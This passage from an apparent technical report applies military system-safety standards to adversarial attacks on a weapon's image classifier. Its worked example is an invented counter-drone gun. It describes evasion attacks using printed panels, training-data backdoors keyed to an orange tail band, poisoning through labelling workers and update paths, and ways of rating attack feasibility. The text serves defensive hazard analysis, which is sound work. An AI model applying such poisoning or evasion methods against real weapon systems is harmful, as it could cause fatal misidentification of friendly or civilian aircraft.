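3. **Harm caused by the external threat.** The attacking aircraft or drone reaches its target. The defense system changes this risk but does not cause it.

To judge the third category, they compare deploying the system with not deploying it. Without deployment, the air threat stays the same, although the missiles can still cause accidents in storage or transport. Deploying the system should reduce the air threat, but the system can become a target and can affect whether a conflict escalates. The reduction in the threat has to justify the other risks.

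For the gun, a shot at a friendly helicopter belongs in the first category, a shot at a hostile drone in the second, and a missed drone in the third. A program could therefore track missed drones without calling them mishaps. It has good reason to keep that record alongside its record of wrong targets, because making the classifier less likely to label a target as a hostile drone would reduce wrong shots but let more drones through.

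Braun and colleagues also consider it mandatory for safety engineering to cover malicious action, both physical and digital. A cyberattack can make a connected system behave dangerously. They accept that this risk cannot be attributed to the system itself, but the system is part of the setting in which the harm arises, so society expects its developers to protect against such attacks. Developers who ignore these attacks cannot reach an acceptable level of risk.

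The argument shows that someone on the development team has to deal with attacks, but a critic could accept this and still assign all of that work to the security staff. It is also unclear which of the three categories cyberattacks belong in. Braun and colleagues treat them separately, excluding them from the third category because an air defense system is not built to counter them. An attack that turns the gun on a helicopter seems to belong in the first category, since the gun causes the harm and its operators did not intend it. A disguise on a hostile drone belongs in the third, because the drone is the threat the gun is meant to stop.

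### Who should analyse attacks

The practical case for keeping attacks out of the hazard analysis is that including them would give safety staff extra work that security specialists are better equipped to do. MIL-STD-882E, published in 2012, states that safety staff are not meant to be responsible for managing hazards in other disciplines. Directive 3000.09 gives the military departments separate duties for software system safety under MIL-STD-882E and for cyber survivability, operational resilience and cybersecurity under Instruction 8500.01. A safety engineer who tried to repeat the security staff's work would probably do it worse, and the two teams might give officials conflicting accounts of the same weakness.

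That argument works better for network intrusions than for evasion attacks, because an attacker can put a marking on a helicopter without breaking into a computer. The Department of Defense directive covers adversarial attacks and spoofing in a clause on "robust AI", separate from its clauses on safety and cybersecurity. It also lists anti-tamper mechanisms next to software system safety under MIL-STD-882E, so it doesn't divide accidental from deliberate causes as clearly as the separate duties suggest. With responsibilities spread this way, each team could reasonably assume that another was analysing the marking.

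Under the standard, safety staff are not responsible for other disciplines, but all disciplines that use its method should coordinate, because measures "optimized for only one discipline may create hazards in other disciplines". For example, a security feature that locks the gun when it detects tampering could leave the vehicle's crew undefended. The word "should" makes coordination a recommendation, and it applies to disciplines "using this generic methodology", so security staff who follow Instruction 8500.01 could argue that it does not apply to them.

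Even so, who analyses a hazard does not determine whether the resulting harm counts as a mishap. Fire protection engineers may analyse a fire hazard in detail, but a fire that could kill the crew still belongs in the tracking system. The safety engineer could likewise record the hazard of engaging the wrong target and ask the security tester to analyse how an opponent might cause it. The safety staff would then stay within their responsibilities, and the risk that an official accepts would still include the attack.

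Relying on every program to choose the own-side reading is risky. Koopman and Widen warn against stretching old definitions by reinterpretation, because organisations concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to choose whichever meaning costs least. On that view, the department should settle the question in the standard itself, which it could do in a revision F. Until then, a program can state in its safety plan that harm caused through the weapon's behaviour counts as a mishap, whoever triggers it. The standard describes its definitions and requirements as a minimum, so a program is allowed to include attacks and may fall short if it excludes them.

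## Tracing an attack on a learned component to a mishap

Once a program counts harm from an attack as a mishap, the best place to record the attack in the hazard tracking system is the causal factor field. The Department of Defense standard describes a full tracking record in its optional Task 106, and gives hardware, software, people and the operational environment as examples of causal factors. An opponent's attacks fit under these headings, although opponents are not listed. A marking stuck to a helicopter belongs to the operational environment. A backdoor in the model's weights counts as software, because the standard's definition of software covers computer data as well as instructions. Training pictures are harder to classify, because they never run on the gun.

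The hazard is that the gun can treat a friendly aircraft as a hostile drone, whatever the cause. An adversarial attack should be recorded as one cause of this hazard, not as a separate hazard. If one record lists all the causes, the engineer can see which mitigations work against every cause and which work against only one. With separate records, different officials might each accept part of the risk without seeing the total.

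### From access to mishap

An evasion attack on the counter-drone gun has to pass through six steps before it kills anyone:

1. **Access:** an opponent's agent gets a few minutes alone with a friendly helicopter at a refuelling point.
2. **Changed input:** the agent sticks printed panels to the fuselage. The gun's camera later sends a sharp, accurate picture of them.
3. **Wrong output:** the classifier labels the helicopter "hostile drone".
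4. **System action:** the gun turns towards the helicopter and prepares to fire.
5. **Failed protection:** the operator sees the label, has a few seconds to decide, and does not veto the shot.
6. **Mishap:** the gun shoots the helicopter down and the crew die.

A backdoor attack follows the same path from the wrong output onwards, but it starts much earlier. Suppose a worker at a labelling company adds a few hundred pictures of aircraft with an orange band around the tail, all labelled "hostile drone". The classifier learns from these pictures to label aircraft with the band as hostile drones, and the army installs it on all 200 vehicles. The backdoor has no effect until an aircraft with an orange band flies past, perhaps years later. The opponent may have painted the band, or the aircraft may be an air ambulance that happens to have one.

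The missed-drone hazard has a shorter chain because the operator has no shot to veto. After the wrong label, no safeguard protects the drone's target unless another sensor raises an alarm.

The operator is the last protection against a wrong shot, but research for the Navy gives reasons to doubt how well that protection works. Berzins, Barton and Kroll (2021), summarising a year of work at the Naval Postgraduate School in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, unexpectedly found that a major cause of accidents with automatic controls was people's lack of awareness of the situation when the machine handed control back to them. Supervisors also lose skill because they rarely practise the task themselves. The gun's operator is in a similar position, because seeing hundreds of correct labels gives little practice in spotting a wrong one.

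The team recommended emergency training during routine operation and early warnings when the system meets unusual conditions. Such a warning could help in fog but might not help against an attack. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a longer report from the same project, Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain that attackers can craft inputs close enough to the training data to pass a filter for unusual ones.

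Too many warnings are also a problem. Kroll and Berzins describe a 2009 collision on the Washington, DC, metro that killed nine people. An alarm had reported a faulty track circuit at the site, but dispatchers were getting about 8,000 such alarms a week. An engineer who lists an alarm as a mitigation therefore needs to estimate how often it will sound for no reason.

### Two completed worksheet rows

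The table shows the two attacks side by side, with fields adapted from Task 106. All the details are invented. The probability level is undetermined because it depends partly on an opponent's choices.

| Field | Evasion attack | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The classifier can label a friendly or civil aircraft "hostile drone" while the gun is armed | The same |
| Subsystem and mode | Camera and classifier; gun armed | The same |
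| Applies to | Any classifier release that the panels deceive | Every vehicle running a release trained on the altered pictures |
| Causal factor | Someone attaches printed panels to a helicopter, which change its label | Someone adds mislabelled pictures to the training set, so that an orange tail band produces "hostile drone" |
| Effects | The gun follows the helicopter and prepares to fire | The same, on any vehicle that sees the band, in war or in an exercise |
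| Mishap | The gun shoots down the helicopter and kills its crew | The gun shoots down an air ambulance and kills the people aboard |
| Severity | 1 Catastrophic | 1 Catastrophic |
| Initial risk assessment code | 1, with the probability level still open | 1, with the probability level still open |
| Candidate mitigations | Block the shot unless radar shows an object as small as a drone; block it if the target sends a friendly identification signal; warn the operator if camera and radar disagree; inspect aircraft before flight | The same radar and identification blocks; restrict and log changes to training data; compare labels with those of a classifier trained on separately sourced pictures; keep an older release ready to reinstall |
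| Verification | Fly marked helicopters past guns that cannot fire | Audit the data records; force a false "hostile drone" label and check that the gun blocks the shot |
| People responsible | Safety engineer, security tester, airfield security | Safety engineer, security tester, training-data team |

The radar block appears in both columns because it acts after the wrong label and doesn't depend on what produced it. An engineer can also test it by feeding the gun a false label, without having to find the opponent's trigger. Earlier controls each miss some causes, since controls on the training data don't address panels on a helicopter and aircraft inspections don't address a backdoor triggered by a legitimate paint scheme. This is a good reason to fund controls on the later steps of the chain first, although an opponent who learns about the radar check may try to deceive the radar too.

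Two of the mitigations have gaps. A civil helicopter may not send the identification signal, so the interlock may not protect the air ambulance. The comparison classifier helps only if its training pictures come from a different source. If both suppliers copied the same public dataset, both classifiers could contain the same backdoor and give the same wrong answer.

### What the functional hazard analysis contributes

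Two of MIL-STD-882E's optional tasks divide the analysis well. In Task 208, functional hazard analysis, the engineer lists the system's functions and works out what would happen if each one stopped, got worse, gave a wrong result or acted at the wrong time. The Department of Defense wants the first version of this analysis as early as possible in the design.

For the gun's function of labelling a track, the engineer might write down four failures:

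- With no label, the gun cannot engage, and a drone may get through.
- A late label gives the operator less time to veto.
- A wrong label can lead the gun to fire on a friendly aircraft.
- An outdated label can do the same, if a drone's label stays on the track after a helicopter crosses the drone's path.

An opponent could cause all four, for example by dazzling the camera, filling the sky with decoys, using printed panels, or flying a drone close to a helicopter. The engineer doesn't need to know any of these methods to see that a wrong label can kill people, so the analysis can rate the function's severity before anyone chooses a model or collects pictures. It also produces design requirements, such as detecting when sensors disagree or recovering after losing the camera.

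The same feature limits the analysis, because a single entry for "wrong label" covers both a fault that affects one aircraft in 100,000 and a backdoor that affects every aircraft with an orange band. The engineer has to look inside the component to tell them apart.

### What the subsystem hazard analysis contributes

An engineer can trace an attack on a learned component to a mishap using Task 204, the subsystem hazard analysis. The engineer looks for the ways a component can fail, including design defects, timing errors, human errors, single failures that can cause harm on their own, and failures that share a cause. The task covers commercial and government-supplied parts as well as custom ones, and it treats people as components. The same approach suits the people who prepare the gun's training data, such as labelling workers, even though they are not part of the gun.

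Another provision, which matters more for a learned component, applies when a separate team develops the software. The contractor doing the analysis must obtain and use the output of each phase of that team's formal development process. These phases include design, coding and testing for ordinary code, and for the classifier they should also include collecting pictures, labelling them and training the model. An engineer can use this provision to ask for the records of each phase, although the standard does not name them.

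The contractor must also update the analysis after software design changes. Retraining can change which aircraft the gun treats as hostile without changing any code, so a supplier could argue that the design had stayed the same. A cautious program would state in the contract that each retraining counts as a design change.

### Where to look in the training pipeline

Causes of a mishap can enter at every stage, from the choice of training images to the last update in the field. Kroll and Berzins treat poisoning as a failure of data integrity and note that organisations use tools for protecting integrity less widely than tools for keeping data secret. Evidence of tampering is also harder to get than evidence of a leak. Nobody knows how often such attacks succeed, so a hazard log with no recorded poisoning is weak evidence that none has happened.

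An attack may also have come through borrowed software. According to Kroll and Berzins, AI developers rely on a lot of library code that few people have checked for security, and many data-processing tools cannot verify users' identities or limit their access. An intruder in such a tool could change labels without touching the gun's software. Even someone who can only query a model may learn enough to build better disguises.

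The update path needs the same attention. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) describes a hypothetical ship's crew downloading an update for a weapon already on board. A poor connection interrupts the transfer several times, the file arrives damaged, and misplaced checksums (short codes that reveal a damaged file) make the crew think it is sound. The damage is accidental, but an opponent could exploit the same path. A correct checksum would reveal the accidental damage but would not stop an opponent who can replace both the file and its checksum, so the weapon would also need to check a digital signature.

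Nagy and Miller pair 31 root causes of AI failure with at least 15 weapon functions, such as storage, navigation and target identification, which gives at least 465 combinations to assess. (Their table of functions has only 13 entries, which would give 403.) The causes come from Johnson, whose work Green also uses. Only four of them are adversarial attacks: hacking, deception, inserting false data and taking control of the system.

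Most programs will have far fewer combinations, because Nagy and Miller require the causes only for functions that use a learned component. The gun has one such function, so its engineer starts with 31. The overlap between causes is a more lasting problem. "Corruption in the training datasets" is listed separately from the adversarial attacks, but a backdoor planted by a labelling worker belongs under both. The engineer has to record it once and link the entries, or may count its probability twice.

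### The Navy's sandbox

Navy engineers have tried both hazard analyses on learned functions in a "sandbox", a fictional program whose technology they based on real naval research (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*). The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), which certifies the safety of Navy weapons, funded the sandbox.

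In the scenario, two robots walk to one person and must deliver hazardous packages at the same moment, because the recipient will not wait and a late robot might hand its package to somebody else. They follow satellite navigation until they are close, and then a neural network trained largely on synthetic pictures takes over and recognises the recipient's side profile. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. As with the gun, a recognition error sends something dangerous to the wrong target.

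The team found no gaps in how the functional hazard analysis identifies which functions matter for safety. A function's severity and its degree of control over the system are the same whether it is learned or hand-written. The team recommended adding three columns. The first records whether the function is learned. It scores one point if developers built the function from approximations such as simulated data, and another if the training samples cover only part of what the function will encounter. The other two columns record why ordinary code could not do the job and why the function has to act without a human or conventional check.

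The questions added to the subsystem hazard analysis cover damaged data at the component's interfaces and how the developers gathered the training data. An engineer would ask whether corrupted messages call for more training, whether the team can find or simulate enough corrupted examples, and whether those examples resemble real corruption. These questions are useful for a failing sensor or a noisy data link, but less useful against an opponent, who can look for a kind of corruption that the training left out.

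Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards also counted the theft of a package as a safety concern, though they noted that a traditional program would leave it to security. They included it because the neural network has to steer the robot away from thieves, and they wanted to study that function. This is a sensible precedent for the gun. If a learned component has to cope with hostile people, its analysis has to include them.

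The team published before the sandbox was finished. They had analysed the designs of all the learned functions but were still building them. They did not compare their forms with the ordinary ones on a finished system, so their work shows that an engineer can fill in the extra columns, but not that the columns reveal hazards that engineers using the ordinary forms would miss.

### Defenses against adversarial examples

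The Naval Postgraduate School project studied whether a learned component could resist an attack by itself. A Navy weapons center sponsored the work to inform NOSSA's decisions. The project covered *adversarial examples*, the crafted inputs used in an evasion attack. The printed panels on the helicopter are physical adversarial examples.

The researchers searched the literature, discussed earlier work in a seminar, and had students examine possible mitigations. They judged that no published defense was viable. One software toolbox alone contained 50 methods of generating adversarial examples. On a poster about the project, Berzins and colleagues wrote, "There is no known effective defense against adversarial examples." In the next line, they announced a new defense of their own that performed better than all previously known methods. Both statements can be true because a defense can outperform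 the others and still fail too often for use in a weapon.

That judgement describes the literature of 2021, so an engineer should not cite it as a finding about later defenses. In December 2022, Kroll and Berzins still found neither a complete defense nor strong robustness, but they described methods that can prove a model's output will stay the same if an input changes by less than a set amount. They wanted more research on these methods in military settings before the department put them into safety guidance. For the gun, such a proof would probably cover faint noise across the picture better than a bold printed panel, which changes a small area by a large amount.

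A good test result can also lose its value once opponents know about the defense. Kroll and Berzins compare this to spam filters, which change what spammers send and increase how much they send. They advise building the larger system to detect a fault in the learned component and switch to a backup, and requiring evidence that both the detection and the backup work. This supports the radar block in the worksheet, which can keep the gun safe even if the classifier is wrong.

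Guidance on what to ask of developers has advanced faster than the defenses. In a May 2022 presentation, *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, Nagy (2022) set out 14 tasks across five stages of development, nine of them for an AI development plan that the program would require by contract. A related paper by Nagy explains that the quality and quantity of training data can limit how reliably an AI function performs. Such contract requirements give the safety engineer a way to get the records that Task 204 calls for.

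A proposed reporting program could also supply evidence for hazard records. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, the draft would let department and contractor staff report AI incidents and "vulnerabilities", including exploitable weaknesses that create safety risks. Incidents would include events in which an AI system could foreseeably cause unintended harm, even if it had not yet done so. If the department adopted the program and shared the reports with safety engineers, a problem that a tester found in one weapon could be listed as a causal factor in another weapon's hazard record.

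### A guideword study of a self-driving golf cart

TIGARS, a British and Japanese project, provides a worked example of a hazard record that includes both accidental and malicious causes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of the project's notes, includes a study of a modified Yamaha golf cart intended as a taxi on private land, with automatic obstacle detection and cruise control. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, summarise the study in guidance that the University of York hosts.

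The golf cart team used a hazard and operability study, or Hazop, in which analysts apply *guidewords* to each flow of data in a system. Guidewords are prompts for ways the flow could go wrong, such as data that never arrives or has the wrong value. The analysts then look for causes and consequences. The team kept the standard guidewords but added malicious acts to the possible causes, and concentrated on three interfaces around the learned components. They assumed a skilled attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle, since anyone could buy the same kind of cart and practise on it.

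The published extract shows that the combined record can be simple. For the guideword "no action" on the camera's image feed, the team listed hardware failure and lens tampering as causes. Either could lead to a needless emergency stop, which is dangerous if too frequent. For both causes, the team listed a cross-check with the laser range sensor and checks before a test run as mitigations. It then recommended diagnostics for a dead camera feed and for poor image quality.

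Bloomfield and colleagues report that attacks on the learned components were a credible threat if someone could alter the components' inputs or outputs. Their analysis led them to suggest more alarms and monitoring for these components. The conventional parts were also vulnerable, since false data sent to the planner could make the cart hit an obstacle that its laser sensor had already detected, or brake in the middle of a junction.

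The lens-tampering entry covers a blocked or damaged view, which is an easier problem than deception. An image-quality check could catch paint on the gun's lens, but it would not flag a sharp picture of a helicopter covered in printed panels. A study of data flows in a running vehicle could also miss the origin of a backdoor, because the altered pictures entered the training pipeline months earlier. The gun's engineer would need to apply the guidewords to the flow of training data too, asking what happens if a label is wrong or a batch of pictures comes from the wrong source.

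The study has other limits. The cart was a research vehicle whose developers had done only preliminary work on security, and the team expected commercial vehicles to be better protected. The team also carried out only the preliminary analysis from a seven-step process. Later steps would have identified specific attacks and ranked them by the skill they required and the harm they could do.

### From a deceived frame to a wrong label

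Neither the sandbox nor the golf cart study staged an attack on a working camera, so neither gives a success rate for the evasion row. A program has to measure that rate on its own weapon, at the distances, angles and light levels at which the gun would fire. The measurement also has to cover the label of the whole track, not only the classifier's output for a single image, because the gun acts on the track's label.

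Suppose, for illustration, that the gun takes 30 pictures of a helicopter and uses the label that most of them receive. If the panels cause the classifier to mislabel 40% of pictures, and errors are independent from one picture to the next, at least 16 of the 30 labels will be wrong in about 10% of encounters. If the panels cause errors in 60% of pictures, that figure rises to about 82%. A modest improvement in the panels, or a slightly closer approach by the helicopter, could therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works.

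In practice, pictures of the same helicopter are not independent, because the panels look much the same from one frame to the next. If they cause one misclassification, they will probably cause more until the angle or distance changes, so taking more pictures gives less protection than the calculation suggests. In the most useful trial, a helicopter would fly complete approaches past the gun, and testers would count how many end with the gun preparing to fire.

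## Assigning a probability level when an opponent is the cause

The engineer still has to fill in the probability level in both worksheet rows for the counter-drone gun. For an attack, the right level depends partly on a number that nobody can measure.

### Why the probability column fits attacks badly

The Department of Defense's example numbers are frequencies, which count mishaps over a chosen exposure. They suit a switch that wears out at a steady rate, but not an opponent who can delay an attack until the gun is needed most.

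As with conventional code, the failure rate of a trained model that no longer changes depends on which inputs it meets. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes this for aircraft software as a sum over all possible inputs x:

failure probability = Σ wrong(x) × Pr(x)

Here wrong(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is how often x turns up in use.

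With no attacker, the gun's classifier labels one in 100,000 friendly or civil aircraft as a "hostile drone". An opponent with printed panels changes the distribution of inputs, Pr(x), by showing the camera images that the unaltered classifier gets wrong. If the panels work half the time, the error rate on aircraft marked with them is 0.5, which is 50,000 times the ordinary rate.

Pai's example is a system that detects "No Entry" signs at airports and warns the flight crew. Its error budget depends partly on the assumption that an aircraft encounters an average of two such signs per flight. That assumption is reasonable because the signs stay in place. Marked helicopters have no comparable average because the opponent decides how many there will be.

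### Splitting the figure into three

The engineer can at least separate what is unknowable from what is only unknown. Sandia National Laboratories has a precedent. Jaeger, in *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)*, defines risk as the likelihood of an attack, times one minus the system's effectiveness, times the consequence. MIL-STD-882E already handles the consequence through the severity category. For the gun, it helps to divide the middle term in two, because testing a classifier is a different job from testing the protections behind it:

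expected attack mishaps per vehicle = a × s × p

- **a** is the chance that, during the vehicle's life, an opponent presents its gun with an aircraft marked to deceive it.
- **s** is the chance that the attempt succeeds, meaning that the gun labels the aircraft "hostile drone" and prepares to fire.
- **p** is the chance that nothing then stops the mishap.

If an opponent might try more than once, a becomes the expected number of attempts and can exceed 1.

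Suppose that a is 0.05, s is 0.5 and p is 0.1 (all invented). The value of p is double the one in 20 used for ordinary errors, on the assumption that an opponent will pick a moment when the operator is busy. The attack path then gives:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025

The gun already had an expected 0.0005 mishaps per vehicle with no attacker, which brings the total to 0.003. That falls in the Occasional range, which starts at 0.001, so the risk assessment code changes from 1D to 1C and the risk level from Serious to High.

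The next table repeats the sum for other values of a and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Chance of an attempt (a) | Attack path | Total with ordinary errors | Code and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 1D, Serious |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00055 | 1D, Serious |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 1C, High |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.003 | 1C, High |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0505 | 1B, High |

The rating changes from Serious to High when a rises above about 0.01. Two engineers with the same test results can therefore report different risk levels if one believes that fewer than one vehicle in 100 will ever face an attempt and the other believes that more will.

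### What testing can settle

The complete-approach trials described earlier would measure s. Feeding the gun false labels, with an operator at the veto switch, would measure p. Operators who know they are in a trial will probably do better than tired ones in the field, so the measured value of p may be too favorable.

Neither measurement has to be very precise. If 15 of 30 test approaches deceive the gun, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 0.31 to 0.69. With a at 0.05, the total lies between roughly 0.002 and 0.004, so the rating is Occasional across the whole interval. A modest disagreement about a, however, can change the rating. The measured s applies only to the panels that the testers tried, and an opponent may design better ones.

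No trial measures a, and a service record with no attempts bounds it only loosely. If all 200 vehicles served out their lives without an attempt, and attempts were independent and equally likely for every vehicle, the record would show with 95% confidence only that a is below about 0.015. That bound is still above the value at which the rating changes. The calculation also assumes that future opponents will behave like past ones, which is its most doubtful assumption.

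### Estimating the chance of an attempt

The most direct approach is to ask intelligence staff for a value of a and put it in the formula. The best argument for this is that no other approach puts attacks and accidents in the same unit, so that an official can add them and accept one total. Omitting the attack path from the record is also a guess, because it in effect sets a to zero. Braun and colleagues similarly call the wider risk from external threats "extremely hard to calculate" but still necessary to weigh.

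The wording of MIL-STD-882E allows a probability estimate to change. The Department of Defense asks for the probability level of a hazard "at a given point in time", and requires officials to accept a revised risk if experience after fielding shows the earlier estimate was wrong. A program could therefore give each event risk its own value of *a*.

The objection to a single number is that it would look far more reliable than it is. Braun and colleagues point out that development can take decades, so a weapon may enter service in a security situation quite unlike the one its designers assumed. Attack rates can change much faster. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The likely result is what Reed and McEvilley, borrowing a term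 from NASA, call an *underappreciated loss scenario*, which is one that analysts have correctly identified but whose likelihood or severity they have underestimated.

The three factors also depend on each other. An opponent is more likely to try an attack that works, so a fix that lowers s will probably lower a too. But the same opponent may turn to another method, which raises the chance of an attempt in a different row of the hazard log. An engineer who changes s without updating a can get both rows wrong.

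### Rating the gun as if an attack were certain

The engineer can instead set a to 1 and report a rating "if attacked". For the gun, this gives 0.0505 expected mishaps per vehicle, or 1B. Every number used in the rating can come from a test, and current events don't change it. Better design also improves it. If the radar check proposed in the worksheet blocked 99 out of 100 wrong shots, whatever caused them, the figure would fall to about 0.0005 and the code would change from 1B to 1D.

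The rating ignores whether an opponent is likely to attack. A Catastrophic hazard is High "if attacked" whenever s × p reaches one in 1,000, and many weapons with a known weakness would exceed that. An official with 40 hazards, all rated High, could not tell from the ratings which to fix first. A program might then spend its money preventing an attack that no opponent has a reason to attempt, while an ordinary fault that kills people every few years remains unfixed for lack of funds.

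MIL-STD-882E also defines risk using the probability that the mishap *will* occur, whereas an "if attacked" rating gives the probability that it would occur given an attack. The program can write that rating next to the official code, but needs its service's approval to use it in place of the code.

### Rating difficulty instead of probability

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, combines the impact of an attack with its *feasibility*, which is rated on four levels from very low to high. Carmakers can therefore rate an attack without estimating the opponent's intentions. The standard leaves the choice of rating method open and gives three examples, which Breier and Hou (2026) compare in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*.

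The attack-potential method is the most detailed of these. An analyst scores five things that an attacker needs and adds up the points. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The last two columns of the table apply the scale to the printed panels with invented scores, one for the team that first designs the panels and the other for someone who copies the finished design.

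| What the attacker needs | Points in the example scale | First team | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 10 | 10 |
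| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 36, very low | 14, medium |

The method is attractive mainly because a security tester can fill in most of this table from experience, without guessing what a foreign government will want in ten years. The survey *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses the attack-potential method to rate attacks on vehicles' camera systems. The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar position on medical devices. Its February 2026 guidance, as quoted by Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to hospitals, states that historical data and modelling cannot quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident. Censinet advises scoring how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness instead.

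The objection to using difficulty is that it is almost as hard to pin down as probability. In the invented example, a leak of the design raises the panels' feasibility from very low to medium, although the gun has not changed. If the opponent copies the design onto its own drones to make the gun miss them, the window of opportunity is unlimited and the total drops to 4, which means high feasibility.

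Breier and Hou found the same instability in attacks on car electronics. In one of their cases, an electromagnetic pulse disrupts the check on a software update, which could also help someone load a tampered classifier. This attack scores 27 points for the first attacker and 11, 15 or 21 for later ones, depending on their access to the vehicle. The same weakness can therefore receive any of the four ratings. Much of the difference comes from the time scale, which rises from 4 points for a month to 17 for six months. Breier and Hou also cite complaints from the car industry that the method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" in very different ways.

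The two simpler methods give steadier ratings, but only because they rate every physical attack the same, however well the component is protected. One looks only at the attacker's route and rates any attack that needs physical access as very low feasibility. The other uses an exploitability score from a common system for grading software flaws. Any score up to 1.05 means very low feasibility, and a physical attack cannot score above 0.91. It is also unclear which route applies to panels that a camera sees from 500 metres away, since whoever makes the panels never touches the gun or its network.

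Breier and Hou's remedy is to rate the copier unless there is evidence that each new target needs fresh work, and to give no credit for resistance without evidence of it. That would suit the gun, which may serve for decades after the first panels appear. It doesn't answer a deeper objection that Schröder and Breier (2024) raise in *RMF*. They built a framework for measuring the security of machine learning in autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value can represent an attacker's effort. They used four values instead, which an analyst has to interpret separately.

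Even a perfect difficulty rating could not be combined with the gun's other figures, because an engineer cannot add "medium" to 0.0005. The service would also need to approve a matrix that used difficulty in place of probability. And hard attacks are not always rare, because a state at war may be willing to devote six months and several experts to one.

### Leaving probability out

MIL-STD-882E has a separate route for software, which sets how much analysis and testing a function needs without first estimating how likely the function is to fail. The case for using it here is that the department has already adopted it for a similar problem. Reed and McEvilley describe level of rigor as a response to anomalous and unpredictable software behaviour, and an opponent's behaviour fits that description well. They also treat insufficient confidence as a risk in its own right, so a program that had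 never tested the classifier against panels would have to report that gap, regardless of its assessment of the opponent.

*Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification* (Hegna, 2019) makes the best argument against this route, though it is about software in general, not attacks. Hegna, a retired safety engineer who calls the work "experienced but non-scholarly advocacy", argues that the standard measures hardware and software hazards in different ways, so nobody can rank one against the other. An official deciding between a better classifier and a better brake on the gun's turning motor would have a risk level for the brake but only a list of completed tasks for the classifier. The route also mostly postpones the question, because its findings still feed into a risk assessment for the whole weapon.

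For the gun, the most honest record would probably combine two of these approaches by giving both the rating "if attacked", which rests on tests, and the value of a at which the official code changes. If the code changes at 0.01, an official doesn't need to know whether a is 0.03 or 0.07. Intelligence staff may also find it easier to judge whether a is above or below that value than to estimate a itself.

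This record also shows when the exact value of a no longer affects the code. With a radar check that blocks 99 out of 100 wrong shots, the code would stay at 1D until the average vehicle faced about two attempts in its life. The program could therefore accept a Serious risk without settling how likely an attack is, provided the opponent cannot also deceive the radar.

### Common cause across the fleet

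So far the calculation has treated one vehicle at a time, but all 200 run the same classifier. Pai's account implies that identical models make the same mistakes on the same inputs, so a trick that defeats one gun may defeat them all. Safety engineers call this a *common cause*, one event that defeats several protections, or several weapons, at once.

The attack path has a probability of 0.0025 per vehicle, which gives an average of 0.5 aircraft lost across the fleet. Very different situations can produce that average. In one, each vehicle has its own 5% chance of an attempt, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. In the other, there is a 5% chance of a single campaign against all 200 vehicles and, if it happens, a 50% chance that the panels deceive the shared classifier on every vehicle. In both, operators fail to stop one wrong shot in ten.

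| | Separate attempts | One campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of aircraft lost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 39% | 2.5% |
| Chance of losing five or more | About 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 40 |
| Average loss if the campaign works | Not applicable | 20 |

The risk assessment code is 1C in both columns, but the campaign is about 150 times as likely to bring down five or more aircraft. Braun and colleagues repeat a related warning from Koopman and Widen that a system with a good overall balance of risk can still behave unacceptably under specific conditions.

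A toll of 20 depends on the attempts coming close together, because an army would switch the guns off after the first few losses. An opponent who controls the timing has good reason to group the attempts. Sticking panels on 200 helicopters would be hard, but a backdoor or a raid of disguised drones needs much less access. The opponent needs only one captured gun to practise on.

Carmakers limit the same problem by giving each vehicle its own cryptographic key, so that a stolen key opens only one car rather than every car of that model. The nearest equivalent for the gun would be to train two classifiers on separately sourced pictures and install each on half the fleet. If each classifier still had a 50% chance of being deceived, independently of the other, the chance of losing about 20 aircraft would fall from 2.5% to 1.25%, but there would also be a 2.5% chance of losing about 10. The average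 loss would stay at 0.5 aircraft, so the change would not improve the program's risk assessment code, and the program would have two models to test and maintain.

Breier and Hou address this by assessing separately how far an attack can spread. If the impact is major or severe and an attack that succeeds against one unit also works against others, they require test results before anyone may claim that the component resists the attack. A weapon program could do the same by adding two fields to its hazard log, one for the number of vehicles that a single successful attack would defeat and one for the chance of losing five or more aircraft in a single campaign.

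## Software control and level of rigor for learned functions under attack

An engineer can apply MIL-STD-882E's separate method for assessing software to the gun's classifier without knowing how likely an attack is. The result depends instead on what other safeguards could stop a mishap, and an opponent may be able to change them.

### From control category to required tasks

The Department of Defense defines five software control categories in the standard's Table IV, shortened here:

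| Category | What the software does, and what else could stop a mishap |
|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | It controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect an error and step in |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | It controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or it displays information on which an operator must act at once |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and redundant, independent protections cover each defined hazardous condition |
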